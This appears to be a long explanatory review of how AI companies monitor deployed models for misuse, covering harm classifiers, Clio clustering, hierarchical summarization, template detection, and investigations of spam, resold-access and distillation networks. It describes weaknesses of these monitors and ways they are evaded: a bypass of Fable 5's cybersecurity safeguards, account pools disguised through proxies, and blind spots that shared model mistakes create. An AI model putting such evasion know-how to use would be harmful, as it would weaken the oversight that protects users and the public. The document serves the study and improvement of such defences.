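The tests contain labeling mistakes. Across seven tests, the small version of HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its makers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifiers disagreed with the English test labels, and judged the label wrong in 51.5%. One test had labeled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting such labels cut the miss rate to 3.1%, but the makers relied on their own constitution, so another company might disagree with some corrections.

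A good average can also hide serious failures in some languages. On a multilingual test, the same small version flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a mostly European group of languages. A company that used it worldwide could mistake a rise in Hindi traffic for a rise in misuse.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for classifiers trained from a constitution and tested on real traffic. The first version, in 2025, made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version cut the refusal rate to 0.05%. The added cost is now about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

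Most of the saving in compute comes from using two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't inconvenience the user. In an intermediate version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses one unit per exchange, screening 100 exchanges takes about 33 units and rechecking 10 takes another 10, for a total of 43 units instead of the 100 needed to run the better classifier on everything. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that computes a score from Claude's activations. It adds very little compute because Claude has to compute the activations anyway.

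The refusal rates of the two versions, 0.38% and then 0.05%, are not strictly comparable because Anthropic measured them on traffic from different periods. A low refusal rate also does not measure recall. To test recall, Anthropic had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours. In 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all the test questions about weapons.

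Other models take the policy as input each time they classify something, so a company can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects, and for companies with few examples. A product review site, for instance, could write its own definition of a fake review. The model also outputs its reasoning, which can include invented rules.

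OpenAI tested its policy-reading models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger of the two public models scored 46.3%, and OpenAI's internal version scored 52.2%. These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Still, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

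Having a model read a policy also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, reasoning about safety used as much as 16% of all computing. The company therefore often runs a fast classifier first to pick out conversations on sensitive subjects, and the policy-reading model examines only those. Astra's misuse monitor works this way.

Systems from 2026 are faster. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model that gives its verdict in a single token and explains it only on request. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes one that arranges policies in a tree, finds the relevant policy, and checks the item against it. This takes 240 milliseconds on average, and the model classified 93.72% of 7,033 test cases correctly. But giving an older classifier a new policy may not work. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard accepts a policy as context but still classifies by its own fixed categories.

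### What a score leaves out

A score shows how well one item fits a category, but it leaves out the details that would link that item to others. In the forty requests for a plumber's review, those details are the plumber's trade and the repeated wording. OpenAI acknowledges a more dangerous version of this problem in cybersecurity, where a user can combine steps that are each allowed, across several sessions or accounts, into something harmful.

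Defenders of classifiers reply that a company can add up the scores for each account, as OpenAI does. When an account passes a certain level of risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review, and sometimes a person examines the account. OpenAI can then suspend the account or have the model refuse more of that user's requests. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can label each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off everyone else.

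Repeated flags are much stronger evidence than a single flag. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. An account with 1,000 harmless exchanges a month would average one false alarm every two months, and would have only about a 1.4% chance of three or more in a given month. But this assumes that the mistakes are independent, and a toxicology student might trigger the same false alarm every evening. Adding up scores by account also doesn't help with the forty review requests, because each account made only one.

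A harm without a category gets no score of its own. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block excludes cheating in games, bypassing CAPTCHAs, and scams that don't involve malware from their scope. Other classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider all of them harmful. But a low cybersecurity score could mean either that a conversation is harmless or that it's about something else. Since people can't realistically read all the unflagged traffic, as Sumers and colleagues point out, a gap in the categories may go unnoticed for a long time.

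Categories can also become outdated. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find software flaws only if other widely available models can find them too. As those models improve, a request that should once have been blocked becomes acceptable, even if its wording hasn't changed. A classifier trained on last year's examples would still block it.

Defenders reply that companies can now update classifiers quickly. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. A model that takes its policy as input could adapt even sooner. Either way, someone has to notice the problem before anyone can write a new rule, and with Fable 5, researchers at another company noticed it.

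A company can also write broad policies to catch harms it hasn't thought of. When Fable 5 blocked almost all biology, it blocked dangerous uses of biology that nobody at Anthropic had imagined, along with people's questions about their lab results. Sumers and colleagues went further and instructed their monitor to flag anything overtly harmful. Both methods work only if the harm is recognizable or belongs to a subject that already worries someone, so neither would have caught ChatGPT's goblins. A policy of flagging anything odd would cover the goblins, but people would disagree about which conversations were odd, and without agreed labels nobody could choose a sensible threshold.

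## The case for using the two together

A classifier can only detect a category that someone has already defined. Clustering can suggest new categories, but clusters change from run to run, so they can't reliably track how common a behavior is. Supporters of combining the methods therefore use clustering to discover behaviors and classifiers to measure them. For example, an analyst who notices a cluster of requests for fake reviews writes a definition of a fake review and builds a classifier to count or block such requests. Later clustering runs can show where the classifier goes wrong.

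Researchers who study the internals of language models have had a similar argument. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. These tools had done worse than other methods at detecting concepts that researchers named in advance, such as whether a text mentions dogs. Peng and colleagues reply that the tools are still good at finding concepts nobody has named. A poor detection score is therefore no reason to reject the tools for discovery, and the same could be true of clustering.

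### From a discovery to a classifier

Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024), in *TnT-LLM*, describe the whole cycle, which they tried on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in a small sample, in about 20 words.
2. The model reads a first batch of summaries and drafts a list of categories.
3. It reads further batches, notes where the list fits badly, and revises it.
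4. Using the finished list, the model labels a larger sample.
5. Those labels train a small, cheap classifier, which can then label all the traffic, including new conversations as they arrive.

The small classifiers did about as well as the language model, and sometimes better. But they learn from the model's labels, so they can also learn its mistakes.

Microsoft later used this method on M365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew categories from WildChat in this way, merged them with categories from product managers, and put the final list into a classifier's instructions. The classifier sorted 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026. It also sorted 5.3 million prompts from June to September 2025, when the share of requests for information fell by 5%. The researchers could measure this trend because they applied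 the same categories throughout.

The categories came from ChatGPT logs and what product managers expected, so they might not cover a use specific to M365 Copilot. About 8% of the February prompts, or roughly 14,000, were ambiguous or didn't fit any category. A company could cluster those prompts to look for new uses.

A company should avoid counting how often a new category appears in the same conversations that suggested it. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, make this point about social science, where researchers often derive categories from a set of documents and then test a theory on the same documents. If they try enough categories, one will probably seem to show an effect by chance.

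Suppose 2,000 clusters each average 100 conversations a week, and users' behavior doesn't change. Weekly counts will still vary, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100), so the busiest cluster in a given week will typically have around 135 conversations. An analyst who picks out the busiest cluster might report a 35% rise that is only noise.

Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data at random before anyone looks at it. Researchers explore one part freely, settle on their categories, and then count the conversations in each category using only the other part. The cluster that looked busiest in the first part would probably be about average in the second. But this leaves fewer conversations to explore, so a small group may be harder to notice.

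### Clustering what a classifier doesn't recognize

Makers of customer-service chatbots have used a version of this cycle for years. The chatbot's classifier matches each request to an *intent*, such as booking a flight. If no intent gets a high enough confidence score, the software stores the request as unrecognized. *Gaining Insights into Unrecognized User Utterances in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2022) reports that a large system can collect tens of thousands of unrecognized requests a day, and describes a commercial tool that clusters them.

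The tool uses a variant of k-means that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It takes the requests one at a time, adds each to the most similar cluster if the match is close enough, and otherwise starts a new cluster. It repeats this until the clusters stop changing, then sets aside those below a minimum size. On requests to a chatbot about Covid-19, it found a cluster of 28 about how Covid differs from flu and one of 17 about Covid in pregnancy. Such a cluster might warrant a new intent, provide new wordings for an existing one, or reflect a brief surge of interest that needs no permanent category.

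In a typical run, about half of the requests are not assigned to any cluster. The tool's makers consider these requests of limited importance, which is reasonable for a chatbot that answers common questions, but a safety team would have more reason to worry about them.

The method also doesn't transfer easily to harm classifiers. When an intent classifier has low confidence, the request doesn't closely match any of its predefined intents, so these requests are a promising place to look for something new. But a fraud classifier gives a low score to nearly every harmless conversation. The conversations it doesn't flag make up almost all of the traffic, so clustering them is little different from clustering everything.

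### Using clusters to check classifiers

Clustering can also reveal mistakes in the classifiers a company already runs. Tamkin and colleagues tested Anthropic's safety classifiers on 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in October and November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how harmful each conversation seemed, giving it a *concern score* from 1 (a friendly chat about favorite books) to 5 (an explicit threat of violence). The researchers compared the average concern score in each Clio cluster with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged.

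The two measures had a correlation of r = 0.71, so differences in concern score account for about half of the variation in flag rate between clusters (r² ≈ 0.50). The clusters where the measures disagreed were the most useful, because a high flag rate with a low concern score suggests false alarms, and the reverse suggests missed cases.

| Conversations | What the classifiers did | Likely mistake |
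|---|---|---|
| Advice on résumés and job applications | Often flagged them | False alarms |
| Programming questions related to security or networking | Flagged several clusters | False alarms |
| Combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* | Often flagged them | False alarms |
| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | Flagged too many | False alarms |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often failed to flag them | Missed cases |
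| Novels with extreme sexual and violent content | Flagged 60% | Missed cases |
| Unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% | Missed cases |

Tamkin and colleagues suspect that résumés triggered the classifiers because they contain many personal details, as do conversations in which someone is trying to track or target a person. The game statistics may have looked violent because they list weapons and damage. Engineers could mistake one wrongly flagged résumé for a stray error, but a whole cluster points to a cause they can try to fix. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how well the classifiers worked after any fixes.

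The classifiers left 69% of the roleplay conversations unflagged, but this figure may overstate the number of missed cases. Some of those conversations may have broken no rule, and in others Claude may have refused the request. Anthropic also had other classifiers that were not included in this comparison.

The comparison also treats the concern score as correct, although a model produced it. To check the scoring, people rated the same 200 conversations they had used to check Clio's summaries, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. Because half of that sample was flagged traffic, it probably contained far more extreme cases than ordinary traffic does. A model can get a high correlation on such a sample by separating obviously harmful conversations from obviously harmless ones, even if it ranks borderline cases badly.

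The concern score is itself a predefined measure, though a broad one. It can expose a gap in a narrower classifier, but only for behavior that Claude recognizes as harmful. ChatGPT's goblins would probably have had both a low concern score and a low flag rate, so there would have been no mismatch to prompt a closer look. A cluster's average score also hides single high-scoring conversations. If 999 conversations score 1 and one scores 5, the average is 1.004.

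### Filters that limit an open search

The predefined step sometimes comes before clustering. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. The company had tested for risks beforehand but knew it could not foresee them all, so it used Clio to look for risks it had not anticipated. Claude first picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio clustered a large sample of them. Safety staff used the results to refine their safeguards and take action against accounts that broke the rules.

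Anthropic did something similar in the months before the 2024 US elections. Claude 3 Haiku classified each conversation, yes or no, by whether it related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election, "even if only loosely". Clio then clustered the conversations marked yes. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as one about explaining the US political system. Others led to deeper review, in which staff could run Clio again, read some of the conversations and, where necessary, remove accounts.

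Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed involved general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policies already prohibited. This shows the search was useful for enforcement, but it's weak evidence that clustering found a kind of harm nobody had imagined.

Filtering makes sense when a subject is rare. If one conversation in 200 involved computer use, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about 500 of them, and a new kind of misuse might appear once or twice. Filtering first gives Clio many more relevant conversations to work with.

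But the filter also limits Clio's open-ended search to the subject that Anthropic chose. Suppose someone uses Claude to write football posts for a network of accounts, planning to spread political messages once the accounts have followers. The football posts have no visible link to politics, so the filter would probably reject them and Clio would never cluster them.

Screening can discard relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or actions, and they checked their light screening step. It removed just over 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk or a related warning sign. A model then classified the remaining conversations by fixed criteria, and Clio clustered descriptions of the behavior.

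Some of those criteria came from an earlier, more open look at the data. The researchers chose four warning signs, including users treating Claude as an authority and users depending on it in daily life, because these had stood out in their first analyses. The signs also had to be ones a model could recognize from a single conversation.

Anthropic used the same order in its 2026 study of personal guidance. It sampled a million conversations from March and April, cut them to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to pick out the ones where people asked for guidance. If the classifier misses an unusual way of asking, the later analysis can't include it.

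### Summarizing the summaries

Hierarchical summarization, a method Sumers and colleagues published in February 2025, combines open-ended reading and classification in one system. Anthropic built it for computer use, where a click farm might consist of thousands of clicks that each look harmless.

In the first stage, a model reads one interaction, meaning everything Claude received and what it produced in reply. This can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model reduces it to an *interaction summary* of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the language. Anthropic keeps the summarizer's exact instructions secret so that users can't easily write text to fool it.

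The second stage combines these summaries, usually for one user, into a *usage summary* that breaks down what the user has been doing, analyzes possible harms, and cites the interactions that best illustrate them.

The model's instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples of each. The model assigns a tier along with its summary of one interaction or a user's whole pattern of use, and the tier helps determine which reports people review. This part works like a predefined classifier. The open-ended part is an instruction to flag overtly harmful use even if the written list doesn't cover it.

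That instruction caught the attempts to buy explosive precursors, the clearest example Sumers and colleagues give of a harm outside the list. The example shows that a model can use its general knowledge of what is harmful to fill a gap in a list, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can do the same for harms that are hard to recognize.

Anthropic's staff checked the interaction summaries against the originals, using both real traffic and the company's own attempts to provoke misuse. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures include summaries with minor faults. They also apply to summaries of single interactions, whereas the usage summaries contain broader claims that are harder to check.

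For usage summaries, a reviewer first read the report. If it seemed to show a violation, the reviewer read the cited interactions and a random selection of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable, and used the reviewers' judgments to measure the system's precision and recall and to improve its instructions. But if a report left out a harm, the reviewer had no reason to open the original interactions, so the measured recall could be too high.

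Apart from activity by people testing the system, the most harmful behavior Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic also uses the findings to decide where it needs new classifiers, so that it can measure what it has discovered. Sumers and colleagues do not name a classifier that was created this way.

Hierarchical summarization can also correct a classifier. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of invented prompts, it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms. But on real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. By summarizing several flagged conversations together, the method correctly identified them as discussions of current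 events.

### Cost, reviewers and shared mistakes

Critics can object that running two systems costs more than running one. Clustering a sample is cheap, but hierarchical summarization has to read every interaction in full before shortening it. In 2025, Anthropic described using hierarchical summarization to monitor computer use and possible cyber harm.

Wan and colleagues' cycle answers much of this objection, because the expensive model reads only samples and the cheap classifier handles the rest. But a behavior has to appear in the sample before anyone can build a classifier for it. If it occurs in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it.

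People's time is harder to save. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of how organizations monitor AI systems in use, finds that software does most of the detecting, alerting and responding, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and analyzing faults. Combining the methods adds to that work, because someone has to decide what each new cluster means, define a category and check the classifier's labels.

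Good tools can reduce how much people have to read. Sumers and colleagues' reports direct reviewers to particular interactions, and harm tiers put the worst cases first. The customer-service tool picks a few common but distinct requests from each cluster, so an analyst doesn't have to read hundreds of near-copies. These tools save time once a system has found something, but a person still has to decide whether an odd, harmless-looking pattern matters.

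The most serious objection is that the two methods may share mistakes. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, either specially trained or given written instructions. Claude also writes Clio's summaries and titles, and it gave the concern scores in the audit. If Claude doesn't recognize something as harmful, the classifier may give it a low score, the summary may omit it, and the audit may show that the two methods agree.

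If a classifier and a clustering system each miss 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they always miss the same cases, together they still miss 10%, and the second system adds only false confidence. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but none of the published tests of Anthropic's systems described here measures it.

Supporters can reply that mistakes depend on what a model reads as well as on which model reads it. The nuclear classifier's false alarms became easy to recognize once a system read several conversations together. Clustering can also reveal repeated requests across accounts even if Claude doesn't flag any of them individually. A company could also use another developer's model for one of the steps, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

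Better models should also help. The more capable judges that Sheahan tested also rated the severity of faults more accurately, as measured against labels from human experts. Those labels provide a check that doesn't rely entirely on another model. But a better judge can still make some of the same mistakes as the classifier it is checking, and experts can label only the conversations they are given.

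## Spam networks and resold accounts

A group of accounts can do harm together even when none of its conversations looks wrong. In the plumber example, a classifier can correctly give each of the forty requests a low score and still miss the fake-review business. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help. If 4,000 honest customers asked for similar reviews in the same month, a classifier that flagged every request would catch all forty fakes, but only about 1% of the requests it flagged would be fake.

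Click farms also do harm through repetition. Suppose an advertiser pays 50 cents for each click on its advertisement, and the owner of the web page gets a share. One click by Claude costs the advertiser 50 cents, and 20,000 clicks cost it $10,000. When Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer, it used classifiers against harms visible in a single interaction, such as creating social media accounts. For patterns such as click farms, it relied on the summaries of each user's activity that Sumers and colleagues describe.

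Looking at each user's whole history helps only if the user uses one account. *Magnet* (2026) describes a detector for people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over many sessions. The detector keeps a running record of what each user has obtained, but it links sessions by user ID and assumes that nobody divides the work among several accounts, which spam networks often do.

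### Three networks found with Clio

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Clio exposed this kind of abuse. In one, a large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords, all about the same topic. Marketers often make such requests, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts and concluded that they were automated and coordinated to produce spam with the free version of Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts for violating its rules against coordinated abuse.

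Another large cluster came from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic prohibits such content, so a classifier could have flagged these conversations individually, but the company doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation. The investigation found that the accounts were coordinated and systematically breaking the rules, and Anthropic says it removed them for the coordination, not the content.

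In the third case, several accounts had heavy traffic that suggested policy violations. Investigators found that the accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission, which is against the rules whatever the buyers ask for, and Anthropic removed them. Of the three cases, this is the weakest evidence for grouping by meaning. Buyers presumably want help with many different things, so their conversations would end up in many clusters. Tamkin and colleagues do not say what the conversations had in common, and a count of messages per account might have raised the same suspicion.

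Innocent people also produce large clusters of similar requests. Hundreds of students with the same homework would look much like the keyword network until someone checked their accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, how many accounts each network had, or whether another system had already detected the networks. The cases are good evidence that clustering can find such networks, but they do not show how many it misses.

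### Matching words and matching meaning

According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these attempts used formats that would have evaded simple string matching. A company searching for the phrase "SEO keywords for garden sheds" would miss "which search terms would bring people to my shed shop?", although both users want the same thing. Clio would probably summarize both as requests for search keywords about sheds and group them together. String matching also requires the company to know which phrase to search for.

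But software can discover repeated wording without being given a phrase. Luo, Shen and Wu (2025), in *LPDetective*, looked for prompt templates, meaning messages in which a program fills a few gaps and leaves the rest unchanged. Their system works in four steps:

1. It groups messages by the sender's fingerprint, a set of technical features that help to identify a user who hasn't logged in.
2. It measures how similar the messages in each group are.
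3. It clusters the similar ones.
4. It turns each cluster into a rule that matches new messages.

For the second step, the system counts how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. It divides this count by the length of the longer message:

distance = number of edits ÷ length of the longer message

Two messages to Microsoft's Bing Copilot asked for "10 phrasal verbs", one with N and the other with K, "different from the above searched". Only one of their 57 characters differs, so the distance between them is about 0.02. A reworded version of the same request would be much further away, because this measure compares spelling, not meaning.

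In the third step, each message starts as its own cluster, and the system keeps merging the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their two least similar messages, so a single odd message can prevent a merger. Luo and colleagues stopped merging at a distance of 0.05. Stopping at 0.3 instead mixed different templates and reduced the F1 score from 94.0% to 76.2%.

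Finally, the system makes a rule by keeping the text that the messages share and replacing the rest with wildcards. The rule for the example above matches any message of the form "[anything] phrasal verbs with [anything] different from the above searched". Each rule has a weight, and the company can refuse a request if the weights of the rules that the message matches add up to at least 1.

Luo and colleagues tested the system on one day of Bing Copilot traffic from March 2024 and on samples from WildChat and ChatLog, another collection of ChatGPT conversations. The last column of the table shows the strongest competing method, a classifier based on XLNet, a 2019 language model.

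| Dataset | Messages | Share from bots | Precision | Recall | F1 | XLNet's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 118,000 | 28.2% | 94.6% | 93.4% | 94.0% | 86.5% |
| WildChat | 15,783 | 15.8% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 85.1% |
| ChatLog | 28,412 | 14.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 85.9% |

The system was also much faster, taking about 0.3 seconds to check 1,000 Bing messages compared with 52 seconds for XLNet.

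The Bing result provides little evidence about discovery, however. The researchers used Bing's existing detection rules to decide which messages came from bots. These rules check things like mouse movements, IP address reputation and fake browser details. The test therefore measures how well text templates reproduce the rules' results, and it would have counted any bot the rules had missed as a false alarm. For the other two datasets, three engineers labeled each message by hand. This is a more independent check, but people looking for automated prompts probably notice repeated templates first, which would favor a system that does the same.

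The system also depends on more than text. When Luo and colleagues skipped the first step, which groups messages by the sender's fingerprint, the F1 score on Bing fell to 85.5%, slightly below XLNet's.

LPDetective begins with clustering but checks new traffic against a list of predefined rules. A spammer who rewrites the template therefore escapes detection until someone mines the logs again, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be slow to identify new patterns. Some rules could also flag ordinary users. One matched 117 messages that began by asking Copilot to shorten a paragraph "without losing important information", which a student might easily type.

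### Finding a network without reading its messages

Critics of clustering can argue that a company can find these networks without reading anyone's conversations. If forty accounts pay with the same card, log in from the same internet address and send their requests at the same second, they are probably connected, whatever they ask for. These checks cost little to run, intrude less on users' privacy, and still work if the operator rewords every prompt.

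*TeleTwin* (2026), a project that simulates influence campaigns on Telegram, describes how social media researchers moved from judging single accounts to building networks of accounts that behave in unexpectedly similar ways, such as posting the same content at nearly the same time. It also warns that language models now make such surface signals easy to avoid. A spammer can have a model write forty versions of a request in a few seconds.

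Many operators don't seem to bother disguising their networks carefully. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated accounts that posted in Chinese within Japanese-language X, and found crude automation used mostly for commercial purposes. X had already suspended about 97% of the accounts. A study of this kind can include only the networks its methods detect, so it is most likely to miss the carefully disguised ones.

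*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that looks for manipulating accounts without using content. It first checks whether a set of ratings is distorted compared with what one would expect, then looks at which accounts took part. An account becomes more suspicious if it repeatedly appears where ratings are distorted. The paper reports AUC, the chance that a manipulating account scores higher than an ordinary one. AUC rose from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to about 0.8 as the researchers reused the same accounts for more of the manipulation. Because the method depends on reuse, it also works poorly on the forty accounts that each made one request.

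Operators can disguise technical data too. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba used to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts connected through home internet addresses and used disposable emails and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

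### What the companies' threat reports credit

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on the networks they shut down. Of these, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) credits clustering most clearly. Its main case was a business that sold political influence. The business ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook and used Claude to decide when each one should like, share or comment on a post. Anthropic says it used Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers together to detect, investigate and ban the accounts in this case and three others. It does not say which method flagged the business first.

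The fake accounts in that case were on social media, but Anthropic describes a single operator on Claude. In five of the nine influence operations in the September 2026 report, Anthropic describes removing just one account. One of those accounts was used to write articles for about 70 fake news sites. A summary of that user's activity could reveal the whole operation without connecting different users.

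Two of the nine investigations began with outside tips, one from an organization that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic attributes the other seven to its own detections or investigations, without naming a method. In several cases it then built automated detectors based on the operation's behavior, which turned the discovery into a predefined rule, as happened with LPDetective.

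Reports give technical data more credit in cases of resold access or *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, and other technical traces. One company's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times.

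The content of the prompts also mattered. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looks harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times. Clustering should reveal this kind of repetition, though Anthropic credits classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" and doesn't mention Clio.

Resellers can hide such repetition by mixing it with other people's requests. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation with unrelated customer traffic. According to the September report, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. These requests came from ordinary users, so they looked like normal use. Anthropic says it uses technical data and signs of irregular activity to identify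 proxy services' accounts, and has separate classifiers for distillation.

Over two weeks in April 2026, the operators of a network of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real users. The apps told users that everyone on them was human. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Most of the operators' Claude accounts came through proxy networks, and Anthropic often catches such accounts with its general checks for account abuse.

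Sometimes, though, a single conversation can reveal a network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in which some users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a network whose members asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about how to avoid detection on Facebook. A per-conversation classifier could flag either of these, even if it missed every message the operators wrote for their victims.

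These reports are weak evidence about which method works best. Many of the signals they list, such as the language of the prompts or the use of a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), may have helped investigators identify a network after something else had exposed it. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp exposed the network. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page attributes the company's leads to detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources, but gives no figures for each. The reports also cover only detected networks that the companies chose to write about.

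### Planted networks and a fair comparison

The closest thing to a direct test is *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), which planted networks of 50 accounts in real WildChat traffic. Each account sent about as many messages as a typical user, and most of the networks sent questions from datasets used to train models.

Khilar's monitor turns each account's messages into embeddings, combines them into a profile, and compares the profile with the previous month's traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from the norm in the same way. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the monitor detected simple networks in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none in earlier tests.

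When the planted accounts mixed in ordinary users' prompts, most versions of the monitor failed, but one still caught the networks in 50% to 96% of weeks. In the earlier tests, almost all the flagged accounts belonged to the network, but they made up only 12% to 31% of it, or roughly 6 to 16 of the 50 accounts, so an investigator would still have to find the rest.

Innocent groups set a limit on any such monitor. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some ordinary group behaves exactly like the network. A monitor that catches the network with probability p will then also raise an alarm about the innocent group with probability p. If the company tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, then:

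π × p ≤ α, so p ≤ α ÷ π

If a harmless group that looks like the network appears in 10% of weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in only 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the network at most 10% of the time. Such groups exist. When Khilar simulated a team testing a model on school math problems from 3 or 10 accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. If a reseller passes on real customers' requests, as Moonshot did, the monitor may have no difference in content to find.

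The test was also easier than real use because the planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts being compared. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 accounts would make up 0.05%. When planted accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that both caught the networks and kept false alarms low.

His results suggest that content works better alongside technical data than as a replacement for it. When he gave the software 30% of a network's accounts, which a company might identify through a shared payment card, it used the similarity of their messages to recover 96% to 100% of the network. The software was also given the network's size, which made the task easier.

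Khilar's monitor is not Clio, and WildChat has no payment data, so the test can't show which approach a company should rely on. To find out, a company would have to run both approaches on the same confirmed networks, using traffic from before it banned them, and give each the same number of human review hours. It could then compare how many networks each approach found, how soon, how many of their accounts it identified, and how many innocent users it led reviewers to investigate.

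If the company tested the methods only on networks it had first found through payment data, payment data would score 100% by definition, and clustering could at best tie. Networks exposed by outside tips, such as WhatsApp's tip to OpenAI, would make a fairer test. The company should also include classes doing the same homework and teams testing a model in the test, so that a method gets no credit for flagging every group of people who ask for the same thing.

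## Emotional uses that were not planned for

People turned to Claude and ChatGPT for comfort, company and help with personal decisions, although Anthropic says it did not design Claude for emotional support and OpenAI says it did not design ChatGPT to replace human relationships. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband breaks no rule, unlike the spam networks, which broke rules that Anthropic had already written. A company has little reason to build a classifier for such conversations until it knows that they are common or that some go badly.

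In the published record, people usually noticed unplanned emotional uses first, through testing, anecdotes and lawsuits. Classifiers then measured these uses, and clustering mostly described what the conversations contained. Clustering should still do well at finding such uses, because they are common enough to form groups.

### The first signs

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, more than 100 outside red teamers tested the model between early March and late June 2024. Quartz reports that during early red teaming and internal user tests, OpenAI noticed language suggesting that people were forming a bond with the model. One person told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI found these cases through testing, not by searching ordinary traffic. It thought they looked benign but wanted to study them further.

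In May 2025, OpenAI remarked on the use of AI for deeply personal advice and added that this use "wasn't a primary focus" a year earlier. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the passage on his blog. In it, OpenAI doesn't explain how it noticed the change.

People were using Claude for emotional support before Anthropic published a study of it in June 2025. Anecdotes about people seeking such support from chatbots were already widespread by then. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the study the company's first formal acknowledgment of this use.

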